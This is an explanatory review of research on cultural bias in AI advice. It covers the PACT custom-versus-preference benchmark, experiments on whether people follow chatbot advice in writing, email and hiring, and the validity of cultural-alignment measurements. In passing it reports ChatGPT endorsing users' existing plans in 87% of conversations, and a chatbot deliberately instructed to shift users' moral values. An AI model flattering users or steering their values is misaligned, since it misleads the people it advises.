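Borah and colleagues' benchmark, PACT, avoids the need for an anchor by stating both the local custom and a personal preference in the prompt, then asking the model which should take priority. The researchers used the scenarios in NormAd-Eti and another 4,007 from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote a preference that conflicts with each custom, such as starting to eat while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. Varying the people's countries, ages and genders produced 318,720 versions.

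Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country determines the custom. In the headscarf scenario from Afghanistan, the actor is an American visitor and the receiver belongs to the local family. There are three configurations:

- The visitor prefers a loose scarf, but her host wants her to cover her hair.
- The visitor prefers to cover her hair, but her host would rather she wore the loose scarf.
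- Both prefer the loose scarf.

The table shows how often each model allowed the preference, as a percentage of its decisions:

| Model | CultureAtlas | NormAd-Eti |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All six models favoured the custom overall. Mistral did so almost every time, and Llama and GPT did so least often. The GPT figures are doubtful because they are identical for both sources and the paper gives a different figure, 36.8%, elsewhere.

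Some models were much more likely to allow a departure from custom when both people wanted it. On the NormAd-Eti scenarios, Llama allowed it 35% of the time when only the actor wanted it, 37% when only the receiver did and 75% when both did. Mistral's rate hardly changed. Five larger open models allowed it only 26% of the time on average, even when both people wanted it.

Whether this is over-adaptation depends on the custom. If a host and guest in India both want to start eating, doing so offends nobody. But the Afghan scenario involves going outside, where strangers and the authorities may object whatever the host thinks. In another scenario, a young visitor from Niger has finished a meal in an American restaurant and can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. If the visitor prefers to round the bill, the waiter earns less. The second configuration makes little sense here,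 since the waiter would have to want a smaller tip.

The models also gave no extra weight to serious reasons. They allowed 24.4% of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of preferences involving serious concerns such as health, diet or privacy. A human adviser would surely treat an allergy differently from a dislike of waiting. Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, so some may be in the wrong group.

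Some of the sharpest disagreements between models were about clothes. One scenario is about whether a man at an Afghan family gathering should put on a taqiyah, a traditional cap, before greeting everyone. DeepSeek's answers always allowed him to go without it, as did 73% of Qwen's. Llama's never did, although it was the most permissive model overall.

### Who gets an exception?

The country in the scenario shifted the models' decisions by 7.8% on average, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed more preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings and fewer in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama was most permissive in scenarios set in Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, and strictest in those set in Bangladesh, South Sudan and Pakistan.

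Stricter advice about Pakistan than about Australia looks like stereotyping, but the scenarios differ between countries. If more of the scenarios about Pakistan concern religion and more of those about Australia concern barbecues, a fair-minded adviser would also be stricter about Pakistan.

The actor's country is a better test, because Borah and colleagues varied it while keeping the custom the same. Models allowed the actor's preference 12.2% of the time when both people came from the same country, and up to 16.7% when the actor was a foreigner. A Pakistani who disagrees with a Pakistani custom therefore gets less support than an American who finds it inconvenient. It makes sense to forgive a visitor who doesn't know the custom, but the actor's preference is the same in both cases.

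Age and gender had small effects on average. The advice favored the person's own preference over custom 15.4% of the time for younger people and 14.0% for older people, and 15.1% for women and 14.3% for men. Individual answers could draw cruder distinctions. In a scenario where someone in Iran prefers to pass things with the left hand, a model advised an older man to follow the custom but allowed a younger man to use his left hand.

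Instruction tuning made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more willing, but it made Mistral and DeepSeek stricter. Meta says it tuned Llama for helpfulness and safety, which might explain Llama's change, but Borah and colleagues could compare only the developers' public descriptions, not the training data.

### People disagree most about their own customs

PACT has no correct answers, so Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people there would consider appropriate. Agreement means the share who chose the more popular answer:

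| Where the scenario takes place | Would follow the custom | Consider the custom appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about the customs they knew best. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. The instructions may have contributed, because participants were told which option followed the local expectation. Someone in Brazil who knows little about Nepal has no reason to doubt a claim about Nepalese customs, but can easily reject one about Brazil. In nearly a third of the judgements about their own country, participants said that the custom listed in the benchmark wasn't what most people would find appropriate. This is a problem for any test that treats one custom per country as correct.

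In one of the Brazilian scenarios, a friend waves someone to the front of a market queue, and the supposed custom is to put the friendship first. Between 83% and 100% of participants, depending on the group, would have stayed in the queue, but models chose this at most 20% of the time. Many of the published percentages are multiples of a fifth or a sixth, which suggests groups of only five or six people. Single scenarios are therefore more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

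The results also don't fit a simple contrast between the individualist West and everyone else. Indians chose the personal preference for themselves 23.9% of the time, the same as Britons and slightly more often than Americans (22.9%), while Brazilians did so 42.1% of the time. People who sign up for online surveys may not be typical of their countries, but AI advice based on the assumption that Indian users care more about custom than American users would have been wrong about these participants.

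Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders. The variation in a model's answers correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed about a scenario. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT.

These tests also show that a model's leaning can change with how the question is asked. When asked what it would do itself, OLMo chose the personal preference 65% of the time, although it had been one of the strictest models on the CultureAtlas scenarios. In one check, it followed the custom 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the options in the main benchmark, which keeps this effect from favouring either side overall, but individual answers can still depend on the order.

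### What should good advice match?

These measurements rest on a disputed question, which is what the advice is for. Every answer has difficulty with the case of the Indian woman who wants to keep her job.

One position is that advice should match the views of most people in the user's society. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) judged advice by whether it fitted the values of the country named in the prompt, and the individualism audit does much the same. There's a good argument for this position, since the woman has to live among people who hold those views, and a company in California has no obvious right to decide how marriages in Lucknow should work.

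But to score perfectly on the audit's item, a model would have to advise her to give way. People rarely ask for advice about customs they are happy to follow, so those who ask are probably more likely than their neighbours to disagree with the custom. Advice that matches the majority view fails these users, and it does the most harm when the custom limits whom a woman may marry or whether she may work. Some protections, such as those in ScopeBench's list of universal norms, also apply whatever the majority thinks.

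*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a subtler target, in which a model should reproduce the whole range of values in a population, including those of dissenters. This works as a goal for thousands of answers taken together, but it can't determine what to tell one person. If 40% of people in a country supported wives working, a chatbot could match that figure exactly by supporting a random 40% of the wives who asked about taking a job.

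A second position is that advice should serve the wishes of the person asking. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argue that sorting people into demographic groups risks smoothing over their differences or even stereotyping them, and propose aligning models with individuals instead. On this view, the woman has said what she wants, and a model shouldn't override that because of her nationality. By the same principle, it shouldn't lecture a woman about independence when she wants to leave her job to raise children.

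A user's stated wish is seldom the only thing at stake. The woman may also want to stay married, and she could lose money, her home or her safety if she defies both families. A model that simply encourages her to follow her dreams does what she asked but may leave her worse off. Other people, such as the American waiter, also have interests.

The third position is to describe the custom and leave the choice to the user. The visitor to Afghanistan would learn what people expect, what could happen if she goes out with her hair uncovered, and that the decision is hers. This approach makes sense because people disagree about their own customs, and Borah and colleagues warn against models presenting contested judgements as authoritative.

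Describing the custom and leaving the decision to the user is less neutral than it sounds. "It's your decision" is an individualist answer, and the audit's judges would probably score it as one. Saying it to someone whose family makes such decisions together takes a side. Describing the custom also means choosing whose version to describe. And some users may just want a direct answer, such as a guest about to sit down to dinner who wants to know whether to take a second helping.

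The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the user hasn't expressed a preference about second helpings, following the local custom is a sensible default, because a wrong guess would only cause an awkward moment. For decisions about marriage and work, advice should follow the user's own aims and use knowledge of the culture to help achieve them. For a woman in India, that could include how to raise the subject with her husband, which relatives might take her side, what the law says and where she could go if he threatened her. This advice requires detailed knowledge of India, but it doesn't assume that she thinks like the average Indian.

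## Does biased advice change what people do?

If a chatbot recommends a sari to a woman who has said she never wears them, its answer reflects a stereotype whether or not she follows it. The answer reinforces the stereotype only if it changes what someone does or expects. She might buy the sari, or a friend who reads the answer might come to expect Indian guests to wear saris. Researchers can show that an answer reflects a stereotype by testing the model, but to show that it reinforces one they need evidence of how it affects people.

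The larger fear is of a chain with three links:

1. People take the model's advice.
2. Their behaviour and writing shift towards the model's default culture.
3. The text they produce enters the training data of later models, which then lean further the same way.

Experiments have tested the first two links, but seldom with advice about manners. The third link is still a conjecture in the studies that mention it.

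### Do people take the advice?

Many people say they follow personal advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

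These results are self-reported, and some people may have done what they were already planning to do. The control group doesn't rule this out, because advice about a hobby is different. People also seem to judge the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when the system justified it badly.

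An experiment with real money found no clear effect of AI advice on charitable giving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence that talking to ChatGPT had no effect compared with getting no advice is weak, so a modest effect remains possible.

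ChatGPT may have had little effect on what people did because it mostly agreed with them. It endorsed what they were planning in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A benchmark of single questions would therefore have been a poor guide to its advice in conversation. The same could happen with etiquette, where a model that states a strict custom in a test may drop it once a user sounds reluctant.

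Donors also have their own opinion about how much to give, whereas a traveller who asks whether to take off their shoes often has no opinion, so they may be easier to influence.

### Writing with American suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI suggestions change how people write, with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, on a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time to complete their sentences. The others wrote without AI suggestions.

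The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, even though it wasn't prompted to give American suggestions. The model wrote about 53% of the text in the Indians' finished pieces, compared with 42% in the Americans'.

The researchers converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared every Indian piece with every American piece on the same topic. The average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both used the model, a small to moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The statistical test treated nearly 7,000 pairs as independent although only 118 people wrote the pieces, so the very small p-value overstates how certain the result is.

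The model also made writing within each country more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. So part of the change came from both groups moving towards GPT-4o's style, rather than from Indians moving towards Americans. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. Using the model moved Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans 0.12 closer to Indians'. That fits a Western slant, but the gap is small and may partly reflect that Indians accepted more of the model's text.

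The leave request is the task closest to etiquette. A simple program could tell Indian emails from American ones 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone. When they used the model, this fell to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", so the national difference had almost disappeared. The model's suggestions for this task were stock phrases such as "finds you well". An Indian employee who accepts them still sends a polite email, but it might differ from the one they would have written alone.

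The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. Three Indian participants who used AI wrote about sushi, while none of those without it did. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, but the share who chose Christmas barely differed (12.5% and 13.9%). Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Descriptions changed more noticeably. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas one who used AI wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

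With the suggestions, the Indians' writing time fell by 35% and the Americans' by 30%, which is not a significant difference. The paper also says that Americans gained more efficiency, but it bases this on each person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. This automatically lowers the score of anyone who accepts more.

### Apologising to the boss

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues tested politeness directly in a more recent experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026). They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, the first without an AI draft. For the other two, the employees could edit AI drafts, one direct and the other full of apologies and deference. In the request for leave to attend a friend's wedding, the direct draft said that missing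 it was "truly not an option for me", while the deferential one included an apology for "this selfish request".

The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and softened requests. Japanese participants used more of them than Americans when writing alone. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed when people used a draft:

| | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
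|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American participants | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft clashed with their own country's style, so the effect isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence. A simpler explanation is that people mostly sent the draft they were given, so those whose own style was furthest from it changed most. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, and people's own style had almost no effect on the final version.

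The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most. They also left out people who didn't open both drafts, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Models also wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese (10.5 markers of deference per 100 words, compared with 7.8 in English), so a Japanese employee who asks in Japanese is less likely to get a blunt draft.

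Nobody sent the emails, and the study didn't test whether people wrote differently afterwards without AI. It does show that people will accept emails in their own name with a level of politeness that isn't their own. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a model's default level of politeness will end up in emails to bosses even if the senders haven't been persuaded that it's appropriate.

### Following a biased recommendation

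The strongest effects come from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to read sets of five CVs and pick three candidates from each set to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally well qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him, so every remaining choice included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

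Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three they saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated them. One set was neutral. The moderately biased set favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time, the rate the researchers had measured in three real language models, or favoured the other group equally often. The severely biased set recommended only one group. The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates, as percentages estimated from the researchers' statistical model:

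| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9.3 | 13.8 |

People reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time. All the results for severe bias differed significantly from those with neutral recommendations and those with no recommendations. For moderate bias, three of the eight comparisons were not significant.

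Even people who called the recommendations poor were affected by them. For high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased against white candidates lowered these participants' chance of favouring white candidates by 44.6 percentage points. The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers worked, reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper calls this a trend because none of the individual comparisons was significant.

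The design made it easy for participants to go along with the AI's recommendations. The candidates were equally good, participants had four minutes, and they had to favour one group, so they could use the AI's opinion as a tie-breaker. Professional recruiters choosing between unequal candidates might rely on it less.

The hiring results come from a setting very different from advice about dress. The participants were judging strangers and bore no consequences, whereas a wedding guest has to wear the outfit. The nearest equivalent would be a manager who asks an AI system which candidate looks more professional, when one of them has braids or a headscarf. If the model favours straight hair, as Claude did in Asare's small test, the hiring results suggest that the manager may well follow its advice. Like the manager, a traveller choosing between two unfamiliar outfits has no strong reason to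 overrule the model.

### Views of other cultures

A few experiments test whether chatbots change how people see another group. Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, had 605 people from the United States and four Latin American countries discuss topics such as abortion with Llama. Some versions of the chatbot presented a range of views from a particular country, and another stubbornly defended one view. Americans who talked to a version representing a Latin American country reported more positive emotions, which were associated with slightly more empathy for other cultures. The researchers found no such link for Latin Americans, who were more likely to call the chatbot disrespectful, and one Brazilian participant said an answer read like a school exam essay.

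The evidence of greater empathy is indirect. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not control how much they enjoyed the conversation, and people who were already more empathetic may have enjoyed it more.

In *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), seventeen Japanese students planned how to prevent conflicts over lifestyle and culture in a dormitory shared with Chinese students. Nine of them consulted a chatbot that represented the views of three real Chinese students, and eight read the same views in a document. Attitudes improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the sample was too small to rule out a benefit from the chatbot. The study also had no group without the chatbot or the document, so the improvement might have come from discussing the problem.

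Chatbots can evidently shift some social attitudes when researchers design them to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes among 53 people, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push each person's moral judgements in a particular direction. An ordinary chatbot with a cultural slant has no such instructions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that ordinary chatbots' advice on marriage and careers tends to be individualist, but did not test whether users became more individualist.

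None of these experiments measured what people wore. A simple, direct test would be to give some people a chatbot's advice before a wedding or an interview and compare their clothes with those of people who got none.

### Back into the training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn that writing shaped by Western suggestions will become training data for later models, but they didn't test this. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by researchers who worked on the hiring experiment, says that similar feedback loops can exist in policing, education and hiring.

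Text shaped by biased advice can reinforce the bias in later models only if people publish it, developers include it in training, and it outweighs the existing training data. A blog post about Diwali is more likely to have this effect than an email asking for leave, which is usually private.

None of these studies measured the quantities that determine how fast the loop runs. As an invented example, suppose that AI helps write half of all new text, and that its help removes a fifth of the difference between Indian and American styles. The difference in new text would then shrink by a tenth. If new text makes up a tenth of the next model's training data, the difference across all the data would shrink by only 1%. The loop would run much faster if developers relied heavily on recent or model-written text, and slower if they sought out local writers.

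### Is a chatbot worse than a guidebook?

Advice is often meant to change what people do. If an AI draft leads an American to apologise more to a Japanese client, it has probably helped, though the same draft might puzzle a boss in Ohio. A visitor who learns to cover her shoulders before entering a temple avoids giving offence just by carrying a scarf. People can also ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask a host.

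Travel guides and etiquette books generalise too. "Don't wear black to an Indian wedding" is a simplification whether it comes from a magazine or a model, and a traveller who has to pack tonight has no time to ask the bride's family. The fair comparison is with what the traveller would otherwise have used, which may be an old guidebook or nothing. By that standard, advice that is right about most families can be useful even if it is wrong about some.

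Unlike a guidebook, however, a chatbot can respond to what its user says, so recommending a sari to a woman who has just said she dislikes them is harder to excuse. Guidebooks also give conflicting advice, whereas leading models tend to make the same mistakes. Finally, a chatbot can write a thank-you letter for its user instead of just advising on it, and the evidence of influence on manners is strongest for this kind of writing.

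Myra Cheng, who studies flattering AI advice, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people", and she worries that this will weaken people's social skills. A wedding guest who asks the host what to wear may feel briefly awkward, but gets an answer specific to that wedding.

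## How far can the measurements be trusted, and what would a sound audit look like?

Researchers often measure a model's cultural leaning by giving it a survey written for people and checking which country's answers its own resemble. Luther and Brown found their American lean this way. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such work on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

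- **Stability:** the result reflects the model, not the way the question is set out.
- **Extrapolability:** a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would.

### When the layout matters more than the country

To test stability, the researchers took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They changed the layout but not the meaning, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between adjacent options. The layout changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

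A shift slightly above 0.114, the standard deviation of the 15 national averages, is a serious problem for fine comparisons. It could make a model seem French instead of German. But it wouldn't move a model from one extreme to the other, because the highest and lowest averages will usually be about 0.4 apart if the averages follow a bell curve.

The researchers also had models compare 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models' preferences on some dimensions changed with the number of points on the rating scale, the role the prompt assigned (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) and whether the model had to give reasons first. Some of these changes to the prompt are less trivial than reversing a list, because a career coach may reasonably value different things from a hiring manager, and giving reasons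 first can improve an answer.

Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference that it wouldn't otherwise show. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked about 11 countries on a scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again ranked them. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time. A test that makes a model choose between a suit and an agbada could produce a similar artefact. But a chatbot often has to recommend one outfit, so a preference that appears only in forced choices can still affect users.

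To test extrapolability, the assumption that results on a few cultural dimensions predict results on the others, the researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This was true of surveys of people as well as of the models' answers, so the assumption is wrong about cultures in general. An auditor shouldn't expect a model that is right about Japanese gifts to be right about Japanese funeral clothes.

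Steering the models with a prompt to answer as people from each of the 15 countries also worked badly. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt optimised with real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Rounding may explain part of the remaining gap, because a model picks a single option while a country's score is an average. Since changing the prompt made such a large difference, a study that uses only one prompt may mostly be measuring how good that prompt is.

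### Separating noise from culture

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of the variation in models' answers is noise. They gave 12 models ten questions from the surveys behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes (traditional to secular, and survival to self-expression). For each question, they measured three kinds of spread. One came from repeating the same prompt with ten random seeds, and another from 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. The third, which they call the cultural signal, was the spread between the 12 models' average answers. They combined these as follows:

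**Noise-to-signal ratio = (spread from seeds + spread from wording) ÷ spread between models**

If the spread is 0.4 across seeds, 0.8 across wordings and 1.0 between models, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, a single run can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and two for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

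In the worst case, changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by at most 0.11 units.

The ratio can make a measurement look less reliable than it is. If the two kinds of noise are independent, adding them overstates their combined effect, and the correct ratio in the example above would be 0.89. The ratio also applies to a single run, and researchers can reduce noise by averaging over many wordings. The "cultural signal" is only how much the models differ from each other, so if all 12 models gave almost the same American answers, the ratio would be high even if their American lean were large and easy to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability, which is necessary but doesn't prove that a test measures culture.

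All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map still landed in its self-expressive half, though their exact positions were uncertain. The other two refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused those about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. Researchers should count refusals separately, because treating them as identical answers would make such a model look perfectly stable.

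### How much of this applies to customs?

A values survey measures opinions, and a model may not have consistent ones. Whether guests in Egypt leave food on the plate is a factual question that training text can answer. Steering also works better for customs than for values. In the CultureLens tests by Arif and colleagues, naming the country improved the advice for at least 74 of 75 countries in all three models. The compression that Eriksson and colleagues found in their 90-society comparison also persisted when they changed the question and the scale.

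Tests of customs are sensitive to format, as opinion surveys are. Defining one answer option substantially changed models' accuracy on NormAd-Eti, and the order of the options changed OLMo's choices in PACT. Tests of customs also require somebody to decide what the custom is, a problem that opinion surveys avoid.

### One website behind several benchmarks

Many benchmarks get their customs from the Cultural Atlas, the Australian website described earlier. NormAd-Eti uses its etiquette section, and CultureLens and CultureForest also draw on the site. PACT, by Borah and colleagues, combines NormAd-Eti with CultureAtlas, which is a separate project from the Cultural Atlas.

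Qiu and colleagues built CROSS, the benchmark of questions about photographs, from a separate group of datasets. It extends CASA, the test of web agents, and *SafeWorld* (2024), a benchmark of customs and laws. GPT-4 Turbo generated the customs in *SafeWorld* for the 50 most populous countries. Another model, Command-R, removed those it rated as not well known but kept any it was unsure about, and GPT-4 then filtered the rest. This tends to leave out customs that models can't generate or recognize, which are the most important ones to test.

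| Benchmark | Immediate source | Where the customs come from |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd-Eti | Cultural Atlas | Cultural Atlas |
| CultureLens | Cultural Atlas | Cultural Atlas |
| CultureForest | Cultural Atlas | Cultural Atlas |
| PACT | NormAd-Eti and CultureAtlas | Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia |
| CROSS | CASA and SafeWorld | Partly GPT-4 Turbo |

Community members review each Cultural Atlas profile before publication (*Our Process*), but the project serves Australians and chose its first 70 or so cultures by the size of their migrant populations in Australia (*FAQ*). As a result, CultureLens covers Samoa, Tonga and Timor-Leste but not Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa.

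The Cultural Atlas profiles that benchmarks turn into answer keys describe what a first-generation migrant is likely to find familiar. The site's *About* page warns that people who settled in Australia decades ago may understand their culture differently from people who now live in their country of origin. It also says that a profile may give extra attention to a minority religion if many of the migrants belong to it, and that readers shouldn't use the profiles to predict how an individual will behave.

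Human checks don't necessarily catch mistakes in the source. The annotators for *CultureForest* had to judge each answer option only by the norm they were given, ignoring what they knew about the country. They were unanimous in 98% of cases, which shows that the options match the norms but not that the norms are true. Three language models determined which norms are strict, and one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was also tested on the benchmark.

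When benchmarks share a source, their agreement is weak evidence about customs. Suppose that any one source is wrong about 10% of customs. Three benchmarks with independent sources would all be wrong about the same custom only 0.1% of the time, while three that copied one source would all be wrong 10% of the time. Agreement between benchmarks that share a source does show that a result doesn't depend on one question format. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are unrelated. CultureLens and the 90-society survey both point to an American default, and the survey's ratings came from people living in those societies.

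### Countries, clichés and single answers

Most of these benchmarks treat each country as a single culture. The Cultural Atlas does so because Australian migration records classify people by country. But customs can differ within a country. In INDICA, fewer than half of those tested were the same in all five regions of India. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that treating culture as fixed can also perpetuate stereotypes.

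Customs also change. Cultural Atlas' *Citation Guide* dates its Afghan profile to 2019, two years before the Taliban returned to power. The website revises its profiles, but a benchmark keeps the text it was built from, so a model could lose points for an answer that reflects a later change.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks that ask the same questions about every country. BLEnD, for example, translates questions and swaps the country, which produced a question about what people in China eat as the main Thanksgiving dish. Other questions, such as what people in Greece do on New Year's Day, invite touristic clichés. Naming the country also gives the model a hint that real users often leave out.

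To avoid this, the researchers had Portuguese students write questions that people raised in Portugal could answer, without mentioning the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% of these right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. On a second set of questions in BLEnD's style, the same instruction made no real difference (55% both times). Gemini evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't apply it when the only cue to the country was the use of European Portuguese.

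Part of the difference came from the students' guidelines, which favoured questions that ChatGPT gets wrong. The guidelines also required one short, factual answer. That works for "Who was the first king?" but would exclude most questions about what to wear to a wedding, where several outfits are fine and local people disagree about others. In the survey by Borah and colleagues, people agreed least when they judged situations in their own country. For questions like these, the best reference norm is the whole range of local opinion.

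### Checking an LLM judge against people

Researchers validate an LLM judge by having people score some of the same answers. Arif and colleagues collected 105 labels from three people on 65 answers, under the same conditions as the judges. The published percentages imply these counts for one of the two judges, a Gemma model:

| | Judge: aligned | Judge: not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Person: aligned | 49 | 13 |
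| Person: not aligned | 2 | 41 |

They agreed on 90 of the 105 labels, or 85.7%. But two raters who labelled answers at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The people labeled 59.0% of the answers aligned and the judge 48.6%. By chance, both would label an answer "aligned" 28.7% of the time (0.590 × 0.486) and "not aligned" 21.1% of the time (0.410 × 0.514), so they would agree about 49.7% of the time. Their observed agreement was 85.7%, which gives a kappa of (0.857 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497), or 0.72.

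Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers should get the same label. If people approve of 95% of a chatbot's advice, a judge that approves of everything will agree with them 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0, which means its agreement is no better than chance.

With only 105 labels, the true kappa could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.85. The judge was the stricter rater in 13 of the 15 disagreements, so CultureLens probably understates how good the advice was. This wouldn't distort comparisons between countries if the judge were equally strict about all of them, but 105 labels across 75 countries are too few to check whether it was.

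Two AI judges can agree with each other more than with people, so adding a second judge is no substitute for human raters. In *CultureLens*, the two judges had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 with the human labels. A judge's accuracy may also depend on which model it is scoring. In tests for *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human labels on 74% to 82% of answers from larger models, but on only 61% of answers from a very small one.

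All these raters worked from a norm that the researchers supplied. To find out whether advice suits a place, an auditor needs raters who live there.

### An audit of dress advice

The audit below is an illustration with invented results. It tests a chatbot's advice on what to wear on 20 occasions, such as a funeral, a job interview and a colleague's wedding, in six countries: the United States, Nigeria, India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil. Because customs vary within countries, each request that names a country also names a city, such as Chicago or Lagos.

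| Condition | Example | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | A funeral in Lagos, Nigeria | 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 |
| Local language | The same request in Yoruba | 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 |
| Stated preference | The English request, plus "I'd like to wear a plain black suit" | 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 |
| No country | A funeral | 20 × 5 = 100 |

The first three conditions produce 1,800 answers, and the fourth adds 100. The five repeats use the same five paraphrases throughout the audit, some brisk and some chatty. Each request also states the user's gender. The auditor sends each request from a new account with no stored history and records the date and the model's version. In Chicago, the local language is English, so the first two conditions are identical and any difference between their answers is due to chance.

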